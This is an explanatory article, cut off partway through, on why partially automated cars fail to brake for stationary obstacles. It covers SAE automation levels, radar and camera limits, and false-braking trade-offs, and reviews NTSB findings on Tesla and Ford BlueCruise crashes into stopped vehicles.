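# Why driving systems that miss stationary obstacles are judged unacceptable, and how that failure differs from the limits of lane assist

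## What do lane assist, partial automation and automated driving each do?

Most new cars have features that warn the driver when the car drifts out of its lane, correct the steering, keep a distance from the car in front, or brake when a crash is close. These features are usually called *driver assistance*, as long as a human remains the driver. Some cars can also steer and control their speed at the same time for long stretches of motorway, while the human's job is to watch.

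A lane feature can lose track of the painted lines. Cars that steer and control their own speed have also repeatedly driven into vehicles stopped in their lane. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs in a hands-free mode struck stationary cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the recorded data showed no braking or steering by driver or car before either impact.

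People tend to judge driving systems far more harshly for missing stationary obstacles than they judge lane assist for its limits. Whether they are right depends partly on what each feature is meant to do.

### The parts of driving

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles. J3016 sets aside the choice of destination and route and divides the work of driving in traffic into six subtasks: steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures.

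Monitoring and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*. Along with steering and speed control, it is one of the three parts of driving that matter most for stopped obstacles. If a lorry has broken down in the lane ahead, the driver or the system has to detect a shape, recognise it as a lorry, work out that it is not moving, prepare to brake or swerve, and then do so. Object and event detection and response covers all of these steps, including the braking or swerving itself.

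SAE International counts detecting the car's position between the lane boundaries as part of steering, but it has no similar note that counts detecting a stopped lorry as part of speed control. Under these definitions, a car can do its share of steering and speed control properly and still fail to detect some obstacles it might hit.

### Six features, one by one

The plainest definitions are in *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

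*Lane departure warning* uses a camera to track the lane markings. When the car drifts towards or across one, the feature alerts the driver with a sound, a light or some other signal. It does nothing else, so the driver has to steer back.

*Lane keeping* uses the same information to move the car back into its lane, either by turning the wheel slightly or by braking or accelerating individual wheels. It is easy to confuse with lane centring, one reason six organisations agreed on a common list of names in *Clearing the Confusion* (AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, National Safety Council, PAVE, and SAE, 2022). On that list, lane keeping reacts only when the car approaches or crosses a line or the road edge. The driver does all the steering the rest of the time.

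*Lane centring* steers continuously to keep the car at or near the middle of the lane, again using a camera to detect the car's position. This is the feature that makes a car feel as if it is driving itself, but it leaves speed and obstacles to the driver or another feature. It can therefore work as defined and still keep the car centred in a lane where a lorry is parked ahead.

The other three features deal with what is ahead.

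*Adaptive cruise control* holds a speed the driver has set, slows to keep a distance from the vehicle in front, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Some versions can also stop the car and set off again. The hardware varies. The Fords in the 2024 crashes had a camera at the top of the windscreen and five radar units, three behind the front bumper and two behind the rear. Ford warns in its manual, which NTSB quotes, that the feature is "not a crash warning or avoidance system", though drivers may well expect it to protect them from a crash because it brakes. The driver still has to steer, and has to brake for anything the feature does not detect.

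*Forward collision warning* compares the car's speed with the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead, and sounds or shows an alert when a crash looks imminent. According to NHTSA, the system's sensors detect slower-moving or stationary vehicles. The system does not brake, so it helps only if the driver reacts in time.

*Automatic emergency braking* brakes hard, but only in the last moments before an impact, so the human still does all the ordinary driving. If the driver is braking too gently, the car adds force, and if the driver is not braking at all, the car brakes by itself. It is meant to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so even a system that works as intended may still let the car hit something at a lower speed.

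### Partial automation is two of these features at once

When lane centring and adaptive cruise control run together, the car steers and controls its speed, which is called *partial automation*. In their common list of terms, AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE call this pair "active driving assistance" and state that the driver must supervise it constantly.

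Ford's BlueCruise is such a pair, with a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Tesla's Autopilot is another. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which summarizes a defect investigation covering about two million cars, defines Autopilot as the simultaneous use of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (Tesla's adaptive cruise control) and Autosteer (its lane steering). In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* confirms that the cruise control is still standard. Tesla could easily drop one and keep the other because they had always been separate features.

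Automatic emergency braking is separate from the steering and cruise control that make up partial automation. On the Fords that NTSB examined, the driver could switch off emergency braking after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, which a buyer might reasonably not expect of a car that steers itself at motorway speed. Emergency braking came back on at the next start, and forward collision warning could not be switched off. With emergency braking off, the car would have relied on the cruise control's ordinary braking, an alert and the driver to avoid hitting a stopped car ahead.

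### Who must notice the obstacle?

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. Its committee expressly rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2, although popular accounts often present the levels as a ranking of how clever the systems are. For stationary obstacles, one column of the table below matters most.

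| Level | SAE name | What the car does continuously | Who must notice the obstacle | Who takes over if the car cannot carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing, though warnings or emergency braking may cut in | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed control | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed control | The driver | The driver |
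| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | The system | The human, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All of the driving, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | The system | The system |

(The name of Level 1 is a nuisance, since most people use "driver assistance" for all the features above.)

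Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering (SAE's chart for the public, printed in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*, 2022). From Level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system*, which does the whole driving task while it is engaged, including watching the road.

At Level 3, the human still has a duty, which is to take over when the system issues a request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that request. SAE International compares this to a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having watched it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, by contrast, has to watch both the road and the feature, and must not wait for an alert. If the cruise control fails to keep its distance in a bend, the driver should see that and brake.

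At Level 4, nobody in the car has any driving duties. The standard example is a driverless taxi that carries customers within a fixed area of a city, and its passengers may sleep. For now, Americans are likely to encounter automated driving this way, since NHTSA states that no Level 3, 4 or 5 technology is on sale to consumers in the United States.

When a car runs into a stopped lorry, the kind of failure therefore depends on the car's level of automation. In a car with partial automation, the driver was supposed to notice the lorry and didn't, even if the car also failed in some way. In a driverless taxi, only the system was supposed to detect it.

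SAE International leaves emergency braking outside its levels of automation, along with warnings and lane keeping, because it acts only momentarily and does not relieve the driver of any part of driving. NHTSA, however, gives lane keeping as an example of Level 1. In an automated driving system, avoiding crashes is part of driving, so a driverless taxi has no separate emergency braking feature like the one the Ford drivers could turn off.

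A level applies to the feature in use, so one car may pass through several levels in a single trip. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is meant to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could be complete enough to establish a level from outside, and that poor performance does not automatically change it. Each level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, and that division stays the same even when nobody is doing the work. A person who falls asleep when a Level 3 system needs them on call still has that role, and a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver.

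### What the definition of partial automation allows

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, daylight and the presence of lane markings. One feature might work only on motorways in fair weather, another only at low speed inside a military base. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to enforce these limits themselves. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are worn over a short stretch, it uses a digital map or follows the car ahead, and if they stay missing, it prompts the human to take over. The standard does not require Level 1 and Level 2 features to enforce their own limits, though some do so in part. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped motorways, at up to 80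 mph, and needs visible markings on both sides of the lane to keep running. With the driver's hands on the wheel, it works on any type of road at up to 113 mph.

A car can hit a stopped vehicle even when the driver is using the feature within its domain. The San Antonio crash happened at just under 75 mph on a motorway that Ford had approved for hands-free use. NTSB reports that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could therefore be using hands-free BlueCruise where Ford permitted it, with a cruise control that would not respond to a stopped car. Emergency braking, if it was on, might or might not have acted.

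SAE International's J3016 describes a Level 2 feature as capable of "only limited" object and event detection and response. There will be events that the feature cannot recognise or respond to, and the human has to complete that part of the task. It sets no minimum for this capability and does not list stopped vehicles, or anything else, as something a Level 2 feature must be able to detect.

The same document's definition of a *system failure* supports this. If a camera breaks and the car can no longer find the lane lines reliably, that is a system failure; in the committee's example, the car shows a malfunction message and the feature switches off. But the term does not cover temporary lapses caused by the design at Level 1 or 2. If a Level 2 car with working sensors drives into a stopped lorry because its designers never gave it the ability to react to one, that is not a system failure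 in this sense. The exemption does not apply at Level 3 and above, where the system performs all object detection and response.

A manufacturer can therefore correctly say that the product stayed within its definition in many such crashes. It is unclear how much that excuses, because SAE International wrote J3016 to describe features, not to approve them. The document imposes no requirements and does not assess performance. It can establish that the human was responsible for noticing the stopped car, but not that it was reasonable to give a human that job in a car that steers itself at 75 mph.

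## Why do cars with cameras and radar miss stopped objects?

Car radar detects stationary objects well, contrary to the common claim that it can't detect them. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) reached this conclusion in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, a review of decades of work on car radar. The software often ignores these objects because its designers deliberately programmed it to.

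A car may hit a stopped object because it ignores the echo or because its sensor never receives one, for example when a van or dirt blocks the sensor's view. In tests for NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) found that road grime and poor repairs considerably shortened the range of cameras, radars and lidars (*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*). A car may also identify an obstacle correctly but too late to stop. The resulting crashes look much the same from outside, but the causes need different remedies.

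### How radar measures distance and speed

A car's radar transmits radio waves, typically at about 77 GHz, and measures their echoes. In most modern units, the transmitted frequency rises steadily, drops back and rises again. An echo from 150 m away takes a millionth of a second to return. The transmitted frequency rises slightly in that time, so the radar can calculate the distance from the difference between the echo's frequency and the one it is now transmitting. Common units have a range of more than 200 m and are accurate to about 0.1 m, according to *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review by Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues.

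Speed comes from the Doppler effect, familiar from the changing pitch of a passing siren. When a car approaches an object, the echo returns at a higher frequency than the radar sent:

Doppler shift = 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength

The frequency of a radar echo shifts by twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength, because the car's approach compresses the wave on the way out and again on the way back. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm, so a car travelling at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle gets an echo shifted by about 16 kHz. If the vehicle ahead is a lorry doing 60 mph, the gap closes at only 10 mph and the shift is about 2.3 kHz.

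Radar can easily pick out moving traffic by its Doppler shift. But a stopped car has the same closing speed as bridges, road signs, crash barriers and the road surface, so the Doppler shift can't distinguish it from them.

*A Novel Approach to Vehicle Pose Estimation using Automotive Radar* (2021) shows one way software can separate stationary objects from moving ones. The researchers drove a car with a commercial radar around the Delft university campus at about 15 km/h. They treated an object as stationary if its closing speed, corrected for angle, was within 0.5 m/s of the car's own speed. They kept the stationary echoes as landmarks and discarded the rest. Adaptive cruise control has usually done the opposite, keeping the echoes from moving objects and discarding the stationary ones.

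### A bridge two degrees above the road

Knowing an object's height would settle many of the doubtful cases, since a car can drive under a bridge but not under a lorry. But measuring height from a distance means distinguishing very small angles. A bridge 5 m up and 150 m away is only about 2 degrees above the horizontal.

Most car radars measure height poorly. Cars move in a plane, so designers arrange the antennas mainly to tell left from right, as *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) explains. The radar in the Delft experiment had an angular resolution of about 8 degrees. At 90 m, close to its maximum range, that is more than 12 m across, wider than three motorway lanes.

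The radar can still separate objects by distance. If a car has stopped 30 m short of a bridge, their echoes arrive at different times and the radar detects two stationary objects, but it can't determine which one is on the road.

In principle the Doppler shift could help too, because the bridge is slightly above the car, so the car closes on it a little more slowly than on an object straight ahead. At an upward angle of 2 degrees and a speed of 70 mph, the difference is less than 0.02 m/s. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) models a car radar that can separate speeds about 0.08 m/s apart, and the Delft radar managed 0.04 m/s, so neither could detect the difference.

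In traditional radar processing, a strong, dense, moving cluster of echoes is probably a car. A stationary cluster could be a railing, a broken-down car or an overpass, and the method often cannot tell which, according to Cvijetic's *Perceiving with Confidence*, an engineering post for the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Bridges are not the only source of confusion. Echoes from the road surface are barely distinct from those of real objects, according to Brühl and colleagues. Scholtes and Eckstein add drinks cans, metal plates, dips in the road and the access ladders on lorries. Evenly spaced barrier posts can even produce echoes that the software interprets as one object travelling alongside the car. *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020), a project that used radar to locate a car in a city, threw out every return from beyond 50 m because the distant ones were mostly clutter. (That was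 a mapping project with older radars, so the cut-off says little about what a current car can do on a motorway.)

Adaptive cruise control reached the market in the 1990s, and its main job is to follow moving traffic. Ignoring everything that stands still removes most of the clutter and barely affects that job. The software usually makes an exception for an object it has already tracked in motion, so it still responds to a car that brakes to a halt ahead. But it may ignore a car that stopped before coming into range, as it would a bridge, because it never tracked that car moving.

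Carmakers acknowledge this limitation in their manuals. According to the Volvo manual that Scholtes and Eckstein consulted, the cruise control cannot detect slow or standing vehicles. Tesla's manual at first described the car as unable to detect stationary vehicles. A later version warned of the problem especially above 80 km/h (50 mph) or when a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stopped one.

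### What the camera adds

A camera resolves angles much more finely than ordinary radar, and in good light its images can easily show that an object is a bridge. Most cars therefore use both sensors, although cameras have weaknesses too.

Software that finds vehicles in camera images has usually been trained on large collections of labelled pictures. It tends to recognise the backs of ordinary cars and lorries, which are common in those pictures, better than an overturned trailer or a fire engine parked at an angle. Even when the obstacle is clearly visible in the image, the software may not classify it as something the car needs to avoid.

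Darkness makes stopped vehicles harder to detect. According to the NTSB, Ford warns in its manual that its emergency braking has limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. Some broken-down cars have no tail lights on.

Distance is also hard to measure with a single camera, because it records a flat picture. One common method finds the point where a vehicle's tyres meet the road and uses that point's angle below the horizon to calculate the distance. For a camera 1.3 m above a flat road, the angle is only half a degree when the vehicle is 150 m away. If the nose of the car carrying the camera tilts by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate can jump from 150 m to nearly 190 m.

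Such errors delay braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car that overestimated distances by 20 per cent. On motorways, the car braked half a second later on average, and at 70 mph it would travel nearly 16 m in that time. The study was about lidar, but an overestimated distance will delay braking whichever sensor produced it.

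### How certain must the car be before it brakes?

Cars use *sensor fusion* to merge data from their sensors into a single estimate of what is around them. This is hard when the radar picks up a strong echo from a stationary object but the camera software finds no vehicle there.

Designers have to decide how confident the system must be that an obstacle is real before it acts, and that threshold depends on the action. The NTSB found that Ford's forward collision warning can act on radar alone if the object is moving, because a false warning does little harm. Emergency braking requires high confidence from radar and camera together. In the Philadelphia crash, the fusion software registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request emergency braking, most likely because only the radar had detected the car.

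Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured the effect of changing the threshold. They fitted a golf cart with a radar, a camera and a motor that pulled the brake pedal. The radar picked out a target up to 25 m away, and the software then counted how many pixels lay on an edge in the matching patch of the camera image. It did this without trying to identify the object, on the theory that real objects have outlines and empty road mostly doesn't.

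With the threshold at 2.5 per cent of pixels, the check confirmed 158 of 159 real obstacles, but also 80 of 158 patches that contained none. Raising the threshold to 8 per cent reduced the false confirmations to 24 but increased the missed obstacles from 1 to 29. In the evening, at the lower threshold, street lights and reflections created so many extra edges that only about 27 per cent of confirmations were correct.

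In staged tests at 20 to 30 km/h, the cart braked for the obstacle in all 33 dangerous scenarios. It also braked in all three scenarios where the object stood safely to one side. The trial was small, the vehicle was slow, and one person labelled all the images, so the exact figures won't carry over to a car on a motorway, but the trade-off between missing obstacles and braking unnecessarily will.

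*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports the same problem with cameras alone, in a simulated driving contest. An early version of the brake acted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong. Cars parked along the kerb were the main cause. The software drew a rectangle around each car, and when the camera viewed the car at an angle, the corners of the rectangle stuck out into the planned path.

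A system can also gain certainty by waiting. Akula and colleagues accepted a radar target only after it had appeared in three updates in a row, which removed most of the ghost echoes. At ten updates a second, this takes about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 9 m. That delay matters little if the obstacle has been in view for a while.

Waiting to confirm a danger leads to more missed collisions when the danger appears suddenly. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a last-resort brake that waits for several consecutive scans. When a vehicle braked in the same lane, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, it missed about a quarter of them, although it braked falsely in only 1.1 per cent of the harmless cases.

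### How far ahead must it decide?

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed multiplied by the delay before braking, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 16 m during a half-second delay.

A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 16 m before it starts to brake. If it then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs another 61 m to stop, so it has to recognise the obstacle about 77 m away, or 2.5 seconds ahead at that speed. This is roughly what emergency braking needs on a dry road. If it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², which is closer to what a passenger would accept from cruise control, it has to recognise the obstacle about 179 m away, or 5.7 seconds ahead.

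Recognition is also harder at the longer distance. The bridge from the earlier example is nearly 4 degrees above the horizontal at 77 m, but only 1.6 degrees above it at 179 m. A system that brakes gently has to decide whether to brake at the longer distance, where its evidence is weaker.

In a *cut-out*, the vehicle in front changes lane at the last moment and reveals a stopped car that the sensors may have had no view of until then. If the gap to the vehicle in front is two seconds at 70 mph, the stopped car appears 63 m away. Even with flawless recognition, and the same half-second delay and hard braking, the following car still hits it at about 34 mph.

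Braking too late to avoid a crash can still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that begins to brake at full force 146 feet (45 m) from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

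Steering may also prevent a collision when braking can't. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined a recorded drive in which the detection software missed a vehicle in the lane ahead for 38 frames. Braking in time would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver. A gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

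### Ford's 65 mph rule

Because of these difficulties, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that were already stationary when the sensors detected them if the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned that the system would mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking without cause would affect surrounding traffic. Its representatives said that the longer distances involved at higher speeds bring "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". They added that Ford's approach to this risk was in line with the rest of the industry.

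With a half-second delay and gentle braking, a car needs about 155 m to stop from 65 mph but only 78 m from 45 mph. The slower car can therefore wait to brake until its sensors provide much better evidence of an obstacle.

Below 65 mph, the cruise control may slow for a stationary vehicle, but only if the sensor data strongly indicate that it is a hazard. It may also fail to respond during a complicated manoeuvre such as a sudden lane change.

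The rule would be easier to defend if another safeguard reliably covered the gap. In principle, emergency braking did, since it worked up to the car's top speed and could act later, when the obstacle was much closer. But Ford told NTSB that it did not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark with enough confidence to brake. That left the driver to cover the gap, and the owner's manual gave general warnings but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

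### A million harmless echoes for each real obstacle

Real obstacles are very rare compared with harmless echoes, so engineers worry a lot about false alarms, even though missing an obstacle can mean a crash at 70 mph.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a car's radar picks up ten harmless stationary returns per mile that could be mistaken for an obstacle, and a real obstacle stands in the lane once every 100,000 miles. Over that distance, the software has to distinguish one real obstacle from a million harmless returns. Suppose also that it recognises a real obstacle 99 times out of 100.

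| Harmless returns it misjudges | False brakings per 100,000 miles | Share of brakings with a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |

Software that correctly ignores 9,999 out of 10,000 harmless radar returns would still brake unnecessarily every 1,000 miles, or once a month for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

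Real errors are less simple than those in this example. A bridge that confuses the software once may do so every morning on the way to work. But the software also gets many readings of each object as the car approaches, so its final judgement should be much more accurate than any single reading. The example still shows why a system can look better in tests than it is on the road. About half the images in the golf cart experiment contained a real obstacle. On a road where almost none do, even the stricter setting, which wrongly confirmed 15 per cent of the harmless patches, would be useless unless other filters had already removed nearly all such patches.

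A car can be right to brake even when there is probably nothing in its way. If missing a stopped car does 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing, then braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above about 1 per cent. That ratio is hard to estimate, because most false braking hurts nobody but a few cases might cause a pile-up. Drivers who lose patience with false alarms may also switch the feature off and lose its protection.

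Even measuring how often a system brakes falsely is hard. Simulations and test tracks can't reproduce everything on a real road, so manufacturers have to drive long distances in traffic and then decide which braking events were justified, often by an engineer's judgment. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes this as a persistent problem. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that false braking occurs less than once per 100,000 miles takes about 300,000 miles of driving without a false braking event.

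### What false braking costs

Braking for a phantom obstacle is dangerous mainly because a vehicle behind may hit the car. In the lidar simulation described earlier, researchers inserted phantom obstacles on a motorway, and the car made an emergency stop in 41.8 per cent of runs. In 38.7 per cent of the affected runs, the gap to another vehicle fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. Most of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so waiting for three readings before braking might have prevented many of these stops.

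Mild braking can also add up to a large loss of speed. In the recorded drive with the missed vehicle, the software also detected an object that wasn't there, for 24 frames. It called for braking at only about 1.5 m/s², but over the whole episode that came to 17.5 m/s (39 mph) of unnecessary slowing.

The drawbacks of cautious braking are easy to overlook when a test doesn't measure them. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* entered a simulated contest that did not penalise a car for being hit from behind, and a car could get full marks for progress after covering only 80 per cent of the expected distance. The paper acknowledges that this scoring rewards cautious braking. On a motorway, the same caution could lead to a rear-end collision.

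Trivial things have sometimes triggered emergency braking. Scholtes and Eckstein cite an analysis by the company comma.ai of ten cases in which the emergency braking system braked and the driver did not. Overhead structures set off two, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road set off two more. They also cite a survey in which Tesla owners complained that their cars braked for no reason and that they failed to brake for stationary vehicles. Cars of the same make can therefore have both faults, and moving the threshold for braking would reduce one but increase the other.

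In two crashes in October 2025, which may or may not be relevant here, another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla Model 3 and killed the Tesla's driver. In Florida, a lorry hit the car in the centre lane of Interstate 4. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched this crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which listed the car's driver assistance as engaged and its speed as 0 mph. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found a very similar case from Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup truck hit the car just after 3 am.

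False braking would explain why both cars had stopped, but so would a driver falling ill while the system held the car still, as Electrek acknowledges. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out the description of events and the software version in both reports as confidential business information. Nobody outside the company can tell what happened, so these deaths show how dangerous it is to be stopped in a motorway lane for any reason, but not how often false braking kills.

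### What newer sensors change

*Imaging radar*, also known as 4D radar, uses more antennas, some arranged vertically, to measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. Measuring height addresses the original reason for discarding stationary echoes, since a radar that resolves 1 degree vertically could separate a stopped car from a bridge 5 m above the road at a distance of 179 m.

Imaging radar doesn't remove the clutter. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the signal processing in conventional car radar as mature, but lists learned methods for suppressing clutter in imaging radar among the techniques still developing rapidly. The data are also still sparse, with few points on each object. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines two radars to fill them out, which also lets the software work out an object's true speed and direction.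 That is probably more useful for crossing traffic than for a stopped car straight ahead, whose speed one radar can already measure.

Better software can extract more information from a car's existing radar. NVIDIA trained a neural network to distinguish kinds of stationary object in radar data. People can't reliably recognise a car in a scatter of radar points, so NVIDIA used lidar to supply the correct labels. Cvijetic reports far fewer failures with stopped vehicles and vehicles under bridges, but gives no error rates.

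*Lidar* measures distance with pulses of laser light. Its shorter wavelength gives it much finer horizontal and vertical resolution than radar. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, for instance, two or three will land on a car 1.5 m tall at 150 m, and the bridge will be about nine beams above the horizontal. Lidar also works in the dark. But according to Brühl and colleagues, rain, snow and especially fog impair it, it needs cleaning, its range is slightly shorter than radar's, and most units can't measure speed directly.

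*Learned occupancy models* divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate whether each one contains something solid, without first deciding what it is. In theory this deals with the overturned trailer, because the model can detect it without having learned what such a trailer looks like. The golf cart's edge check was a very crude version of the same idea. It rarely missed an obstacle, but it also confirmed half of the harmless patches. An occupancy model should do much better, though it still needs a threshold and has to distinguish a concrete block from a cloud of spray.

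These technologies help most when the car receives a radar echo from a stopped object but discards it, and less in a cut-out, when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car. In a cut-out, the stopped car may be hidden until the last two seconds.

A driverless taxi needs a different threshold for filtering radar reflections. Brühl and colleagues point out that common radar filters limit false alarms by keeping strong reflections and discarding weak ones. They consider this inadequate for systems above Level 2, where the car can't rely on a driver to notice what the filter removed.

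## What have investigators found after crashes into stopped vehicles?

With partial automation, the driver has to catch whatever the car misses. After crashes into stopped vehicles, American investigators have often found that neither the car nor the driver reacted until the last second, or at all.

Two agencies do most of the investigating. The NTSB reconstructs individual crashes, names a probable cause and makes nonbinding recommendations. NHTSA looks for patterns across many crashes and can force a recall if it finds a safety defect. The two can blame different things for very similar crashes, because the probable cause of one crash need not be a defect in a whole line of cars.

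### Culver City and Mountain View

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of a motorway in Culver City, California. A fire engine was parked across the lane while its crew attended to an earlier crash. The vehicle in front moved over to get past it. The Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was injured.

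The crash was a fairly slow cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes a stopped one. In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention.

Two months later, a Model X on Autopilot steered left out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit. It accelerated to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion that should have softened the impact.

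According to the NTSB's 2020 report, the car steered into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and the driver didn't react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. The collision avoidance features did not detect the barrier, and Tesla had not designed them to. The steering error came first, but it would have mattered much less if the car had been able to brake for the barrier.

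### San Antonio, February 2024

The two Ford crashes of 2024 are better documented, especially the second. On the evening of 24 February, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving, which may be why he had stopped there. The road was straight, dry and lit.

A woman driving a Chevrolet came upon the Honda first. She changed lanes to the right, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel, and then saw in her mirror that another car had hit the Honda. That car was a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode, travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB found that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to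 avoid the Honda in the five seconds of data before the impact. The driver spent nearly all of that time looking at the navigation screen.

The witness's estimates of the time between her lane change and the crash ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. People are bad at judging such intervals, but even if only 5 seconds passed, the Honda would have been in open view from about 167 m away, roughly twice the distance the Ford needed to stop with hard braking.

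The Honda's visibility is less clear. Neither the witness nor the Ford's driver remembered any lights on it. Police who arrived a few minutes later found the tail lights on and a hazard light flashing. Laboratory examination of a bulb from the left rear cluster showed that a brake or parking light had been on at impact. The Honda was therefore probably not completely dark, although a single lit bulb may not have helped the Ford's camera much.

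Investigators don't know what the Ford's sensors detected, because the module that stores their readings and images from the forward camera saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that the power may have failed too suddenly for the module to save the data. Other modules showed that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it, which the NTSB attributes to the system not detecting a hazard. The surviving data don't show whether the radar received an echo that the software then discarded.

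### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a Toyota Prius was sitting broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The cars were in a dimly lit part of a work zone where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55.

A Hyundai Genesis approached in the same lane and swerved around the stopped Elantra and Prius, but its driver lost control and hit the barriers further on. Shortly afterwards, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The impact drove the Elantra into the Prius and both cars into a Toyota Corolla passing in the centre lane. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

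This time the BlueCruise module retained data from the last two seconds before impact, saved at 0.2-second intervals. The data included the results that the sensor fusion software had computed from the camera and radar.

| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the fusion software | Type | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | Moving | None |
| 1.8 s | 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | Moving | None |
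| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | None | None |
| 0.4 s | 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0.2 s | 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0 s | Contact | Stationary | Requested |

The vehicle at the top of the table was not the Elantra but may have been the Corolla. It was more than a lane's width to the right, and the software calculated that the Ford would need 7.3 seconds to close the gap, which means the other vehicle was traveling at roughly 49 mph.

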